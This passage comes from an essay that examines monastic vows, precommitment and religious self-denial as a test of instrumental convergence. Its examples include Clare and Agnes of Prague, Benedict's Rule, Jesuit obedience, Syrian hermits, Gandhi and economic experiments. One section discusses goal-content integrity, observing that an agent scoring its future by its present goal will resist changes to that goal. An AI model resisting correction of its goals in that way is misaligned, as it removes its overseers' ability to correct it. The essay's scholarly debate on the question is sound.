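If Bartoli is right, the sisters had no legal guarantee in their first years, and got a firm one only after a pope had urged Clare to accept property. Their search for protection would then look more like a response to a threat than a standing policy. But the evidence that Clare valued the guarantee doesn't depend on the disputed texts. At the inquiry into her sainthood, a few months after her death, Sister Filippa testified that Clare had guarded the privilege carefully for fear of losing it, and had commended it to all the sisters at the end of her life.

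Agnes of Prague had a harder fight and stronger allies. She was a daughter of the king of Bohemia, and in 1231, with Gregory's encouragement, she turned down a marriage proposal from Emperor Frederick II. In 1233 she founded a hospital for the poor in Prague, and the next year she entered the convent she had built beside it. Her family gave estates to support the hospital, but Agnes stipulated that none of the income should go to the convent.

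In a letter to Agnes dated 18 May 1235, Gregory IX overruled her, granting the hospital to the convent for ever and assigning its revenues to the sisters' use. Agnes was now in something like a game of suicide chess. She had already given away her property, but she could not be poor without Gregory's consent, and he kept giving the property back. She consulted Clare, who advised her to hold out, and she appealed to her brother, King Wenceslas.

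Almost three years later, on 15 April 1238, Gregory IX wrote to Agnes again, accepting her resignation of the hospital and promising that nobody could force other possessions on the convent. He attributed his change of mind to the sisters' prayers and tears, but politics probably mattered more. Woodslane's *Privilege of Poverty*, a bookseller's summary of a history by Joan Mueller, credits Agnes with exploiting the pope's need for an alliance with Bohemia. Clare had succeeded in 1228 without a king's support, so royal relatives were not essential, but Agnes did use the rank she had renounced to secure her convent's right to refuse possessions.

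Even that influence had limits. Agnes also asked for a rule based on the one Francis had given Clare, but Gregory IX refused on 11 May 1238, partly because he wanted all the convents to follow the same rule. He released her from any obligation to Francis's version, explaining that someone who exchanges a vow for something better doesn't break it.

A privilege from one pope also gave no security against the next. Franciscan Archive's *St. Clare of Assisi*, a dated list of papal letters, records that in August 1247 Innocent IV gave the sisters a new rule, which allowed convents to own property, and cancelled the earlier ones. In June 1250 he let convents return to the old rule. Clare responded by having poverty written into a rule of her own. Innocent IV confirmed it in a letter of August 1253, for her and for all who succeeded her at San Damiano "in perpetuity". The letter is usually dated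 9 August, two days before she died.

Clare probably didn't write the rule alone. The historian Catherine Mooney thinks a group of collaborators produced it with Clare as the driving force, according to *Clare of Assisi and the Thirteenth-Century Church*, Reading Religion's review of her book. Mooney also warns against calling the sisters' poverty absolute, since they had a house, food and clothing. But the sisters kept defending the privilege of 1228 while the friars were accepting shared property, books and permanent houses.

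As this view predicts, Clare and Agnes pursued legal action for 25 years, and Agnes's brother became her patron. But neither woman bought land for security. They sought the power to refuse property and did not use that power to gain wealth.

Agnes's hospital shows how someone who renounces wealth can keep her work going without owning the property it needs. The hospital needed an endowment and kept one. After she gave up the hospital, the Crosiers of the Red Star, a brotherhood that could own property, ran it and extended their work beyond Bohemia in her lifetime. Property was as useful to her mission as the critics of trait-guided agents would expect, but the brotherhood held it instead of her.

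That arrangement did not protect the convent itself. Epistolae's *Agnes of Prague*, a biography on a site that collects medieval women's letters, recounts that churchmen repeatedly urged Agnes to accept property and revenues as insurance against war and famine, but she and her sisters always refused. After her nephew King Otakar II died in battle in 1278, Bohemia suffered plunder, floods and famine, and the convent became a refuge for the sick and hungry. The revenues would have helped to feed them. Agnes died there on 2 March 1282, exhausted by hunger.

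## The view that vows hold back a desire for means that remains

Agnes of Prague turned down revenues for more than forty years, but her refusals don't show whether she wanted the money. Her vow may be better evidence, because people vow to give up things they expect to want. On this view, renouncers want money, comfort and their own way much as everyone else does, and the vow stops them from acting on that desire.

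A monk who lies awake thinking about gold doesn't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about what agents have reason to pursue, not what they crave. But he is also a poor example of someone who has no use for wealth or doesn't care about it, even though he looks like one from the outside.

### Ulysses and the hotel television

In the *Odyssey*, Circe warns Ulysses that sailors who hear the Sirens sing never get home. She advises him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have them tie him up first. The economist Thomas Schelling put this passage at the head of an essay on self-control, *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980). His *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) uses a hotel television to distinguish this kind of self-restraint from ordinary planning. Usually, if he knows he will want to watch a film tonight, he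 books a room with a television. But sometimes he asks for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch, and he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. He lets tonight's preference decide in the first case but tries to frustrate it in the second.

The political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment, most fully in *Ulysses Unbound*. As Bruno Verbeek restates the definition, an agent commits herself if she acts now to remove some of the options she would otherwise have later. Verbeek connects this with Elster's doubt that anyone can choose against her own preferences. If preferring wine simply means that she will take it when someone offers it, resolving not to drink won't help her, and she needs a restraint like the rope that tied Ulysses to the mast.

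Elster also distinguishes why people precommit from how they do it. They bind themselves because they expect a passion, a lasting change in what they want, or a preference that reverses as the time to choose approaches. They do it by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or making sure they don't learn about it.

An agent with stable preferences and no audience never gains by binding itself. It could do anything unbound that it would do bound, so removing an option can't improve its best possible result and may worsen it. Someone who takes a vow must therefore differ from this agent. She may expect temptation or a change of heart. She may have an audience, since, as Schelling points out, restricting your own choices gives you influence over other people's. Or she may value being bound for its own sake, like a nun who wants to depend on others as a beggar does. That last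 case fits the view that ascetic goals are real exceptions to instrumental convergence, so a vow alone doesn't prove a hidden desire for wealth or power.

### What it is worth to be bound

Suppose a monk's cousin will offer him a gold ring tomorrow. Taking it would be worth 6 to him immediately. Refusing it would be worth 10, but only the day after, when he would be glad he refused. Like many people, he has what economists call present bias, and he gives half weight to anything that isn't happening now.

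Today both outcomes are in the future, so he halves their values. Refusing is worth 5 and accepting is worth 3, so he prefers to refuse. Tomorrow the ring is available at once and counts in full, while the satisfaction of having refused is still a day away. Accepting is then worth 6 and refusing 5, so he takes the ring. If he can see this coming, he would accept a burden of up to 2 today, perhaps extra chores, to spend tomorrow at a distant farm. Otherwise he would accept no burden, so the people who seek to bind themselves are those who know their own weakness.

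A fine would also work if it were large enough. If he has to pay it on the spot, any fine above 1 will make him refuse the ring. If he pays the day after, he counts the fine at half its value too, so it has to be more than 2.

He may not need a farm or a fine if he believes that taking one ring means taking the next one too. If two such offers lie ahead, then at the time of the first, taking both rings is worth 6 + 3 = 9 and refusing both is worth 5 + 5 = 10. A lifelong promise can work this way because it turns a choice about one ring into a choice about all of them. But it fails as soon as he persuades himself that this ring is a special case.

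### The devices in Benedict's monastery

Medieval Sourcebook's *The Rule of St. Benedict* dates the Rule of Saint Benedict to about 530. The Rule came to define communal monastic life throughout the Western church, and much of it reads like a manual for precommitment.

Chapter 33 of Benedict's Rule, as translated in Saint Meinrad Archabbey's *Whether Monks Should Have Anything of Their Own*, allows monks to have only what the abbot has given or permitted. Anyone who disobeys gets two warnings and then punishment. Benedict forbids even a book, a writing tablet or a pen of one's own. In a later chapter he tells the abbot to search the beds for hidden belongings, and also to hand out everything a monk needs, down to a needle and a handkerchief, so that no one can plead necessity.

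The monastery's walls serve the same purpose. In Saint John's Abbey's *The Rule of Saint Benedict*, Benedict describes the virtues as tools and their workshop as "the enclosure of the monastery and stability in the community". He wanted water, a mill and a garden inside the walls so that monks would not need to wander outside. He also forbade monks returning from a journey to tell the others what they had seen or heard. In Elster's terms, the walls put some options out of reach, and the silence keeps the monks from knowing about other options.

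A lifelong vow is risky, though, because the person may be in the grip of a passion when taking it. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the poem, he has already ordered them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. With a monk, it is harder to know which self to trust. Schelling lists religious fervour, along with anger and infatuation, among the passing moods in which people do things they later regret. He also worries that the "wrong self" might act first and use the law to lock the other one out.

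Chapter 58 of Benedict's Rule guards against hasty vows. The community leaves a newcomer knocking at the door for four or five days. If he persists, he spends a year as a novice, and someone reads him the entire Rule after two months, again six months later, and again four months after that. He may leave after each reading. If he stays after the third, he writes out his promise of stability, monastic life and obedience and lays it on the altar. Schelling, without mentioning Benedict, suggested that if people kept signing contracts shortsightedly, the law might make them ratify each contract three times at fixed intervals.

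Benedict also planned for monks who might break their vows and leave. When a man takes his vows, the monks dress him in the monastery's clothes and store his old ones in the wardrobe. If he leaves, they return his clothes but keep his written promise.

Usually nobody has an interest in enforcing a private vow. Schelling notes that nobody will complain to the authorities when he skips the twenty push-ups he promised himself, and that a vow has no standing in law. In religious orders, superiors and companions enforce vows. Secular rulers sometimes helped. In medieval England, the royal chancery issued writs for the arrest of runaway monks and nuns.

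Enforcement of this kind makes it hard to tell precommitment from imprisonment. In 1298 Pope Boniface VIII ordered all nuns to live in permanent enclosure, whatever their own rule allowed, and the Council of Trent renewed the order in 1563. A nun confined by papal order has not precommitted to confinement. Some nuns had not even chosen to enter a convent. Arcangela Tarabotti, whose family put her in a Venetian convent as a girl, spent much of her life writing against fathers who did this to save on dowries. The council had tried to prevent such cases by requiring a year's trial and a minimum age of sixteen, and by condemning anyone who forced a woman to take vows. We can't infer from the vows of women like Tarabotti what they wanted to hold back.

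### Who gets the power that obedience gives up

A monk who gives up the power to decide gives it to somebody else, whereas money in a locked box is out of everybody's reach. Benedict describes monks who "walk according to another's decisions and directions", and if forty of them do so, the abbot directs the labour of forty men. The abbot also decides who may have which belongings and can change anyone's rank. Obedience of this kind therefore moves power from many people to one without reducing the total.

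Benedict forbids the abbot to command anything against God's instructions, and requires him to keep the Rule himself and to call the entire community together before any important decision, because God often shows the better course to the youngest. But the abbot makes the decision alone after hearing them, and monks must obey his orders even when his own conduct contradicts them. The main sanction against a bad abbot is that he will answer to God for every soul in his care, which is a strong deterrent only if he believes it and doesn't discount the future penalty too steeply.

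The Jesuits, whom Ignatius of Loyola founded in 1540, took obedience further. Ignatius wrote in their constitutions that a member should let his superior direct him as if he were a lifeless body, which can be carried anywhere, or an old man's walking stick. He made an exception for orders that involve sin. The Jesuits also did more than Benedict to restrain the head of the order. Their general serves for life, but a general congregation can depose him, for example for spending the colleges' revenues on himself. The congregation also appoints assistants who watch over what he eats, wears and spends.

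Fully professed Jesuits also take several lesser vows. They promise never to agree to change the order's rules on poverty except to make them stricter, never to seek high office inside the order or outside it, and to report any member who does. Ignatius probably wanted these promises because he expected able men who had renounced power to go on wanting it. But a founder writes rules with his weakest future members in mind, so the vow against ambition is good evidence that some Jesuits were ambitious, but not that any particular Jesuit was.

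### Experiments with commitment devices

We can't randomly assign people to monasteries, but economists have offered randomly chosen people smaller ways to bind themselves and recorded who accepted. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and 1,777 of its current or former clients. They offered about half of the clients an account that paid no more interest than an ordinary one but locked the money away until the client reached a date or savings goal of their choosing. Some of the others got a visit encouraging them to save, and the rest got nothing.

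Of the clients who were offered such an account, 28% opened one, although the argument about stable preferences implies that no one should want it. Before the offer, the researchers had asked everybody to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger one in a month, and then between a smaller sum in six months and a larger one in seven. Women who were impatient about today but patient about the future were more likely to open the account, as the example of the ring would suggest. After twelve months, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer than in the group that got nothing. These clients used the same kind of device as a monk, but to end up with more money, so the wish to be bound is general and can serve opposite goals.

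Some people will also pay for a constraint on their own behavior. In *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), Frank Schilbach studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India for three weeks. Most of them gave up substantial unconditional payments for money they would get only if they arrived sober. The incentives reduced daytime drinking but not overall drinking, because the men drank in the evening instead.

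Bindings are often too weak. Anett John (2020, *When Commitment Fails*) offered another group of clients in the Philippines a contract under which they chose a penalty for missing their regular deposits. Of those who signed, 55% defaulted. John argues that many defaulted because they had picked a penalty too small to change their behaviour, like a monk who sets his fine at 1 when he needs more than 2.

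The most awkward finding for this view comes from *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), in which Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too seldom. Many accepted, but about half of those who did also accepted a contract that penalised them for going too often. They can't have needed protection from both temptations. Carrera and colleagues attributed much of the demand to confusion about what the contracts were worth, and found little connection between signing one and measured present bias. A vow is much harder to take by mistake than a gym contract, especially after a year of trial and three readings. Even so, the experiment shows that willingness to be bound isn't enough to infer a suppressed desire.

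### People who leave

If vows hold back a strong desire, many people should leave religious life when they can. In 2013 José Rodríguez Carballo, then secretary of the Vatican department that oversees religious orders, published figures for the previous five years. About 13,000 men and women had left in that time, or roughly 2.5 in every thousand each year. At that rate, about 7% would leave over 30 years. The share is probably higher for people who enter today, because many current members are old, and old members seldom leave.

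Carballo said people left mainly because their spiritual life had weakened, they no longer felt they belonged to the community, or they had love affairs. He didn't describe anyone leaving to get rich. If his account is right, the vows of chastity and obedience hold back more than the vow of poverty does. However, church officials may not hear the real reasons, and those who stay may do so partly because they are poor. Under canon 702 of the church's code, people who leave can't claim payment for the work they did as members, although their institute should treat them fairly. A sister of fifty-five with no savings or pension could badly want to leave and still not ask to.

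France removed the legal obstacle to leaving for a time. In February 1790 the National Assembly stopped recognising solemn vows and offered a pension to monks and nuns who wished to leave. Many monks accepted, while most nuns said they wanted to stay. Nuns could remain in their own houses, whereas monks who stayed might have to move in with strangers from other orders. Women also had fewer ways to live respectably outside. Still, the responses suggest that most nuns had been staying for reasons other than the law, while many monks had been staying because of the law or habit.

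### Protecting the goal itself

A sister of twenty-five who wants to live in poverty until she dies faces two dangers. At forty she might briefly give in to temptation and soon regret it, like the monk with the ring, or she might calmly conclude that her commitment was a mistake. A vow for life protects her against both. In the second case, it secures what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, one of the five means on his list.

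Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines this kind of rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button today. She paints all day and doesn't press it. Tomorrow the wall is still half blue, but she no longer wants to finish it, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take a means required by the goals she has at the time.

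A critic replied that Marian goes wrong today, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one without pressing it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They hold that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal if it will no longer have the goal when the failure comes. The critic answered that Marian is instrumentally irrational if she knowingly leaves out a necessary step towards something she wants, and that keeping the goal is such a step. Failure alone doesn't make her irrational, since rain might ruin her wall through no fault of hers. The critic seems to be right, at least when the goal is that the wall should be blue, and not merely that Marian should paint for as long as she feels like it.

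Another participant in the debate made that difference explicit. An agent that scores its future by its present goal will resist changes to that goal, while an agent that scores each moment by the goal it has then would, if it could, give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Schelling's hotel guest scores his future both ways. He lets his later self decide about the film when he books a room with a television, and overrules that self when he has the set disconnected. A woman who wants to be poor only as long as poverty appeals to her has no use for a vow, but one who wants to stay poor for life does. The length of religious vows is fairly good evidence that many people want lifelong poverty.

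Southan adds in the discussion that someone who believes an act is wrong may have a moral reason not to become a person who would do it, and most nuns believe that breaking a vow is wrong. They may protect their goal only out of conscience, so their protecting it isn't evidence that rationality requires them to. But Southan grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he isn't predicting that agents will drop their goals. Bostrom's forecast requires only that agents tend to keep their goals, and Gallow found that tendency even among agents whose desires are drawn at random.

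### Whether the desire fades

Many ascetics would say that this view is wrong about them after the first few years. Benedict warns newcomers that the road is narrow at the start, but promises that they will later run along it with hearts full of "the inexpressible delight of love". At the end of his chapter on humility, he describes a monk who now does easily, out of habit, what he used to do out of fear. Buddhist monks and nuns aim to end craving, and if they succeed, they no longer need a vow to hold it back.

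Some modern evidence supports this. In a study reported in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. About 11% signed up. Smokers who had received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who had not. The effect remained in a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. So at least a few people could stay off cigarettes without the account after using it for a while.

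John Cassian, who lived among the monks of Egypt and wrote about them in the 420s, reported that men who had given away fortunes in gold and land would lose their tempers over a penknife, a needle or a pen. They still wanted to own things, and had become possessive about the little they had left. Cassian's observation may explain why Benedict, who knew and recommended his work, specifically forbade monks to have their own pens.

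Older members may rarely leave because desire fades in everyone or because the people with the strongest desires left early, so the low rate of departure can't show whether desire fades. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people from the novitiate onwards and ask them at intervals how much they still wanted what they had given up.

Benedict expected monastic life to improve monks without ridding them of their vices. He let a monk live as a hermit, free of daily supervision, only after long testing in a monastery. Even then, he described the hermit as still fighting "the vices of body and mind", now without his brothers' help.

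## The view that self-denial earns influence

The hermits of fifth-century Syria seldom had much time to themselves, unlike Benedict's hermit, who fights his vices alone. Villagers came to them for help with lawsuits, sick children and tax demands. On the view that self-denial earns influence, we should expect this, because a hermit gives up wealth but gains influence, which may be more useful.

This view contains three claims that people often confuse: self-denial may produce influence, renouncers may deny themselves to get that influence, and practices such as celibacy and poverty may have lasted for centuries because of the influence they bring. Only the second claim would mean that ascetics seek influence as a means to their goals, like other agents. Self-denial could easily produce influence that nobody was looking for, as when a nun gains authority she never wanted.

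### A vow that only the sincere would take

Suppose villagers can't tell a sincere holy man from a fraud, but will trust anyone who takes a certain vow. Either man would gain 4 from their trust. By taking the vow, a sincere man loses 2, because he cares little for what he gives up, and a fraud loses 6. The sincere man therefore gains 2 overall, while the fraud would lose 2. Only the sincere man takes the vow, so the villagers are right to trust him.

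The vow separates the two men as long as trust is worth more than the sincere man's burden (2) and less than the fraud's (6). If the villagers become richer and their trust is worth 7, both men gain by taking the vow, and the villagers can no longer use it to tell them apart. They would then have to ask for a harsher vow, and one with double the burden (4 for the sincere man and 12 for the fraud) would separate the two again. So a vow can stop being evidence of sincerity when its reward grows too large, and competition for trust can make asceticism more severe.

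A sincere ascetic doesn't have to suffer to earn trust through self-denial. A hermit whose goal is to own nothing gives up nothing he wants when he takes a vow of poverty, and he would take it even if there were no villagers. His goal can be a real exception to instrumental convergence and still earn him trust.

It is less obvious why the vow should be harder on a fraud, since fasting makes him just as hungry. *Religious signaling and prosociality* (Northover, Quillien and colleagues, 2024) reviews several answers. One is that a fraud may be found out. If everyone loses 2 by living under the vow, and a fraud also has a 40% chance of being exposed and losing another 10, his expected loss is 2 + 4 = 6. Another is that a believer expects a larger reward. If both men lose 5 by the vow and gain influence worth 4, a believer who also expects a heavenly reward worth 3 to him comes out ahead by 4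 + 3 − 5 = 2, while the fraud loses 1. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that people who are doing badly in the outside world give up less by leaving it. On that account, a vow of poverty may pick out people with poor prospects as well as people with strong faith.

A recent experiment in Mauritius supports the idea that believers expect larger rewards. Researchers asked about 370 people to imagine either a hike with a heavy backpack or the Kavadi, a Tamil Hindu procession in which devotees pierce their skin and many carry heavy portable altars. Tamils expected less pain and effort from the Kavadi than Christians did, though they may have played down the pain because showing it reflects badly on a devotee. They also expected the Kavadi to cost more money. The two groups differed more consistently about the benefits. Tamils named more of them and thought the ritual more likely to cure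 an illness or solve money troubles.

Martin Lang and colleagues tried a version without religion, using Czech students whom they had classified as cooperators or free-riders based on an earlier game. The students could join an ordinary group or one that made its members throw away 15% of their money before each round, as a sign of good intentions. Of the cooperators, 57% chose the group with this requirement, compared with 32% of the free-riders. If the two types were equally common, cooperators would make up 64% of that group. The requirement therefore raised the share of cooperators, but it didn't come close to keeping free-riders out.

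### Spreading a belief and seeming more than human

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains costly religious acts differently in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009). A man who says that a mushroom is safe may be lying, but if he eats one, he presumably believes it, because otherwise he would not have eaten it. Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. They can persuade others without harming the person who performs them, since the man loses nothing by eating the mushroom if it is safe.

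In Henrich's model, people are more likely to adopt a belief when those who teach it also act on it. A population can then settle into a state in which almost nobody holds the belief or makes the sacrifice it calls for, or one in which almost everybody does both. The sacrifice survives in the second state because it helps the belief spread. A priest might gain nothing from his celibacy, even though it makes his congregation more devout.

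Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect among people promoting solar panels in 58 towns in Connecticut. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 63% more of their neighbours than organisers who hadn't. The organisers chose whether to install panels, so those who did may have been keener and therefore more persuasive, but follow-up experiments also suggested that installing panels made organisers more persuasive.

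Another anthropologist, Manvir Singh, studies specialists who claim powers that nobody has. A shaman says he can see spirits, which his neighbours know ordinary people can't do. If he also goes without things that ordinary people need, his neighbours may find it easier to believe that he is different in other ways. Using existing data on a worldwide sample of societies, Singh found that shamans abstained from food, sex or social contact in 83% of the societies with data.

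Costly signalling implies that the ascetic deserves the trust he gets, and Henrich's account implies that he is at least sincere. On Singh's account, he need not be trustworthy or sincere, and even taboos that involve no sacrifice can earn him influence if they are strange enough.

### Shamans on Siberut

Singh and Henrich (2020), in *Why do religious leaders observe costly prohibitions?*, tested all three accounts among the Mentawai on the Indonesian island of Siberut. Mentawai shamans heal the sick at ceremonies and take home part of the pigs and chickens that the family sacrifices. In a record of 44 ceremonies, one shaman attended 14, the next most popular attended 6, and many attended only one.

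Singh and Henrich first asked 88 people in four regions of the island what shamans must avoid. During initiation and healing ceremonies, the taboos mostly concern sex, work and uncontrolled eating, such as eating while walking. In all four regions, shamans must also give up eating five animals for life: eels, flounders, gibbons, three-striped squirrels and the white form of the simakobu monkey.

To find out how much of a sacrifice the permanent taboos were, the researchers asked 40 people who weren't shamans to sort photographs of 24 land animals by how willing they would be to stop eating them. The gibbon ranked tenth among the animals people most wanted to keep eating, the monkey sixteenth and the squirrel twenty-first. Eels were the second most popular river catch. Nobody mentioned flounders among their favourite sea animals, and several villagers, who lived inland, said they had never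 eaten one, so giving up flounder is no sacrifice. But the Mentawai regard the flounder as a fish split in half, liken gibbons to humans and compare eels with snakes, so these taboos fit Singh's idea of strangeness better than the idea of sacrifice.

Next, 96 villagers heard about two imaginary shamans. One went beyond the usual taboos, either by refusing to eat flying foxes, pangolins and a species of macaque or by never having sex with his wife. The other disliked chilli and liked cassava leaves. The villagers answered 14 questions by choosing one of the two men. The questions included which man was a thief, which would eat forbidden food during a ceremony, which had stronger magic and whose thoughts differed more from a non-shaman's.

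Singh and Henrich excluded 28 people, nearly all of whom had failed checks on attention and consistency. Among the remaining 68, the estimated probability of choosing the self-denying shaman was 0.92 for questions about belief, 0.88 for cooperativeness, 0.84 for supernatural power and 0.78 for difference from ordinary people. Guessing would give 0.5. Including the excluded people lowers the figures to 0.84, 0.82, 0.77 and 0.73, still well above chance. Whether the shaman gave up meat or sex made no clear difference.

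The results support all three accounts but give little evidence about which is more important. Fifteen of the 68 people chose the self-denying shaman on every question, and a statistical analysis of all the answers did not separate them neatly into four traits. Many villagers may have decided that he was the better shaman and then credited him with whatever the question was about. Northover and colleagues add that nobody had to choose between the celibate shaman and the one who avoided three kinds of meat, a comparison that would have shown whether a larger sacrifice earns more trust. The experiment also provides little evidence about competition between real shamans. All shamans are supposed to keep the usual taboos, so keeping them can distinguish a shaman from his neighbours but can't explain why one man attended 14 ceremonies.

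### What observers respond to

After reviewing dozens of studies, Northover and colleagues conclude that the best-supported finding is that members of a religious group trust people who visibly practise their religion. It is much less clear whether those people deserve the trust. In one dice game in Mauritius, Hindus who often took part in the Kavadi were a little fairer to a stranger from a distant village, but frequent prayer and pilgrimage made no difference. In a similar game on the Pacific island of Tanna, people who prayed often cheated less, but churchgoing made no difference. These mixed results fit poorly with costly signalling, which explains the trust as justified, but people can gain influence from trust they don't deserve.

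Observers also don't seem to care much how hard or expensive a religious rule is to follow. In two experiments, American readers learned about Samir, a Muslim student who eats only halal food. Some read that he has to take a bus for an hour to an expensive shop and make his own lunches, while others read that the shop is cheap and five minutes away. Both groups trusted him about equally, and more than readers who learned that he ignored the rules. If this holds for monks, they can earn most of the available trust by keeping their rule, and extra austerity adds little. That would cast doubt on the prediction that the most austere renouncers should receive the most gifts.

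Extra austerity can arouse suspicion. The anthropologist Eleanor Power spent 20 months in two villages in South India and asked nearly every adult to name generous neighbours. People who worshipped at least once a week had almost twice the odds of being named. Those who performed demanding public acts, such as piercing themselves with spears, also had higher odds, but the effect was weaker. Villagers admired these acts but wondered whether the performers were seeking recognition.

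Power also describes two women who fell while walking across hot coals. One had few friends, and the village took her fall as the goddess's judgement on her family. The other had many friends, and people took her fall as a sign of devotion. The second woman's standing affected how people saw her ordeal, and the ordeal also affected her standing, so it is risky to infer from an ascetic's high reputation that the asceticism produced it.

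### The holy man as arbiter

The historian Peter Brown argued in *The Rise and Function of the Holy Man in Late Antiquity* (1971) that self-denial gave holy men influence in Syrian villages. Villagers in the fourth and fifth centuries needed someone to settle their quarrels and deal with landlords and tax collectors. A landowner or an army officer might do this but would expect something in return. Brown argued that holy men took over much of this work because they had made themselves strangers, with no family, land or office to favour.

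One of Brown's examples comes from the bishop Theodoret of Cyrrhus, who wrote the lives of Syrian ascetics. A hermit named Abraham went to a pagan village on Mount Lebanon disguised as a merchant buying nuts. The villagers tried to drive him out when they heard him singing psalms. Then tax collectors arrived and treated the villagers harshly, so Abraham borrowed a hundred gold pieces from friends in a nearby city to pay the villagers' taxes. The villagers had no patron, so they asked him to become theirs.

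Because his friends trusted him, Abraham could direct a hundred gold pieces without owning any of them. His lack of property also gave the villagers a reason to trust him that doesn't depend on signalling. A man without land in the valley gains nothing from how he decides a boundary dispute, so even if he is no more honest than a landowner, he has less reason to judge unfairly.

Symeon, the most famous of these men, stood on a column near Antioch for over thirty years until he died in 459. Visitors came from far beyond Syria. He ruled on disputes, wrote to emperors and pressed lenders to halve the interest they charged.

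Historians have objected that Brown relied on lives of saints, which were written to make readers admire their heroes. Averil Cameron and others have stressed how far such writing created the holy man's authority, so we can't treat it as a plain record of what villagers thought. It also leaves out hermits whom the neighbours ignored, and there may have been many. In later essays, Brown gave more weight to the holy man as an example for other Christians to imitate and less to his role as a rural patron, which brings him closer to Henrich. Brown's work shows fairly well that some ascetics had real authority, but not how often asceticism led to it.

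### Gandhi's vows

Mohandas Gandhi took a vow of celibacy in 1906, while he was a lawyer and campaigner in South Africa. He wrote in his autobiography that he could not serve the community wholeheartedly while also pursuing family life and property. He gave up most of his possessions, and from 1921 he wore little more than a loincloth. In *The Modernity of Tradition* (1967), the political scientists Lloyd and Susanne Rudolph argued that his self-denial was a large part of his political appeal, because many Indians believed that a man who could control himself had gained power and was fit to lead others.

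Gandhi's fast of September 1932 shows how much pressure he could exert. The British government had granted separate electorates to the castes that other Hindus treated as untouchable, and Gandhi, who was in prison, announced that he would fast to death against the plan. B. R. Ambedkar, who had argued for those electorates, gave them up within five days in return for more reserved seats. He gave way because he feared that some of the millions who revered Gandhi would take revenge on his people if Gandhi died, not because Gandhi's self-denial had won his trust. He later denied that there had been anything noble about the fast.

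Other historians think the vows mattered less to Gandhi's success. In *Gandhi's Rise to Power* (1972), Judith Brown traced how he depended on local politicians who brought in supporters for their own reasons. Wealthy backers such as the industrialist G. D. Birla paid for much of his work. India also had many ascetics who never became leaders, so self-denial alone clearly wasn't enough.

Gandhi also could not always direct the devotion he inspired. The historian Shahid Amin studied rumours that spread about him in Gorakhpur district in 1921 and found that peasants credited him with miracles and with orders he had never given. In February 1922 a crowd in the same district, some of them shouting his name, burned down a police station at Chauri Chaura and killed more than twenty policemen. Gandhi was horrified and called off his national campaign. An agent that wants influence as a means to its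 goals needs to be able to direct it, which is hard when the influence comes from a reputation for holiness.

### Whether renouncers are after the influence

Gandhi deliberately used his fasts to put pressure on people. But he kept to his own idea of celibacy even when it lost him support. In the winter of 1946–47 he shared a bed with his teenage grandniece Manu to test his vow. Colleagues protested because they worried about his reputation and about what he was asking of a girl who depended on him, and his stenographer left. Gandhi defended the practice in public. If he had valued celibacy only for the standing it brought, he would have had good reason to stop.

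Some of the Syrian stories also describe men who tried to avoid attention. Abraham arrived in disguise. Theodoret writes that Symeon first climbed a pillar to get away from visitors who kept trying to touch him, although the pillar made him more conspicuous. Carthusian monks have avoided attention more successfully. They live mostly alone in their cells, traditionally publish books without their names and are buried in graves without inscriptions. Any admiration goes to the order, so the individual monk can hardly use it. Their way of life has lasted since 1084, which is hard to explain if monks deny themselves mainly to gain personal influence. Still, each monk's companions and superiors know how he lives, and he may care a good deal about their opinion.

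When the Mauritian researchers asked Tamils to list the benefits of the Kavadi, closeness to God was the most prominent answer, followed by purification. Asked directly whether taking part would make people trust them more, Tamils most often answered that this was only a little likely. People may not know or admit that they care about their reputation, but these answers don't support the idea that reputation is their main reason for taking part.

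The best evidence that people adjust their religious practice to its rewards comes from Indonesia. Daniel Chen studied households before, during and after the financial crisis of the late 1990s, when Qur'an study groups collected donations and could pass some of it to members in need. The families that the crisis hit hardest were the most likely to attend more often. Families that increased their attendance were 49% less likely to need credit or charity for food four months later, compared with 23% for those whose attendance stayed the same. Chen didn't find that economic distress raised attendance in places where banks or microfinance institutions offered loans.

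These families may not have been calculating consciously, but their behaviour fits the view that religious practice is partly a way to get help. But they gave up only a few evenings and could stop when times improved. A woman who enters a convent at twenty-five gives up far more, including most of what she might have used influence for. Even the ambitious Jesuits whom Ignatius worried about need not have renounced wealth to get influence.

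### Why the practice lasts

A practice can persist because of its effects even if nobody adopts it to produce them. If groups with strict rules outlast groups with lax ones, strict rules will become more common, however the founders came up with them.

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested this with records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted the sacrifices each commune required of its members, including celibacy, fasting, surrendering belongings, and giving up meat, alcohol, coffee, jewellery and contact with outsiders. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but the number made no difference in secular communes.

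The example of the two men who each give up 5 for a vow suggests why religion might matter. If nobody expects a reward in heaven, giving up 5 to gain trust worth 4 leaves anyone who takes the vow worse off. A secular commune that keeps adding rules may therefore drive away its most useful members along with its free-riders.

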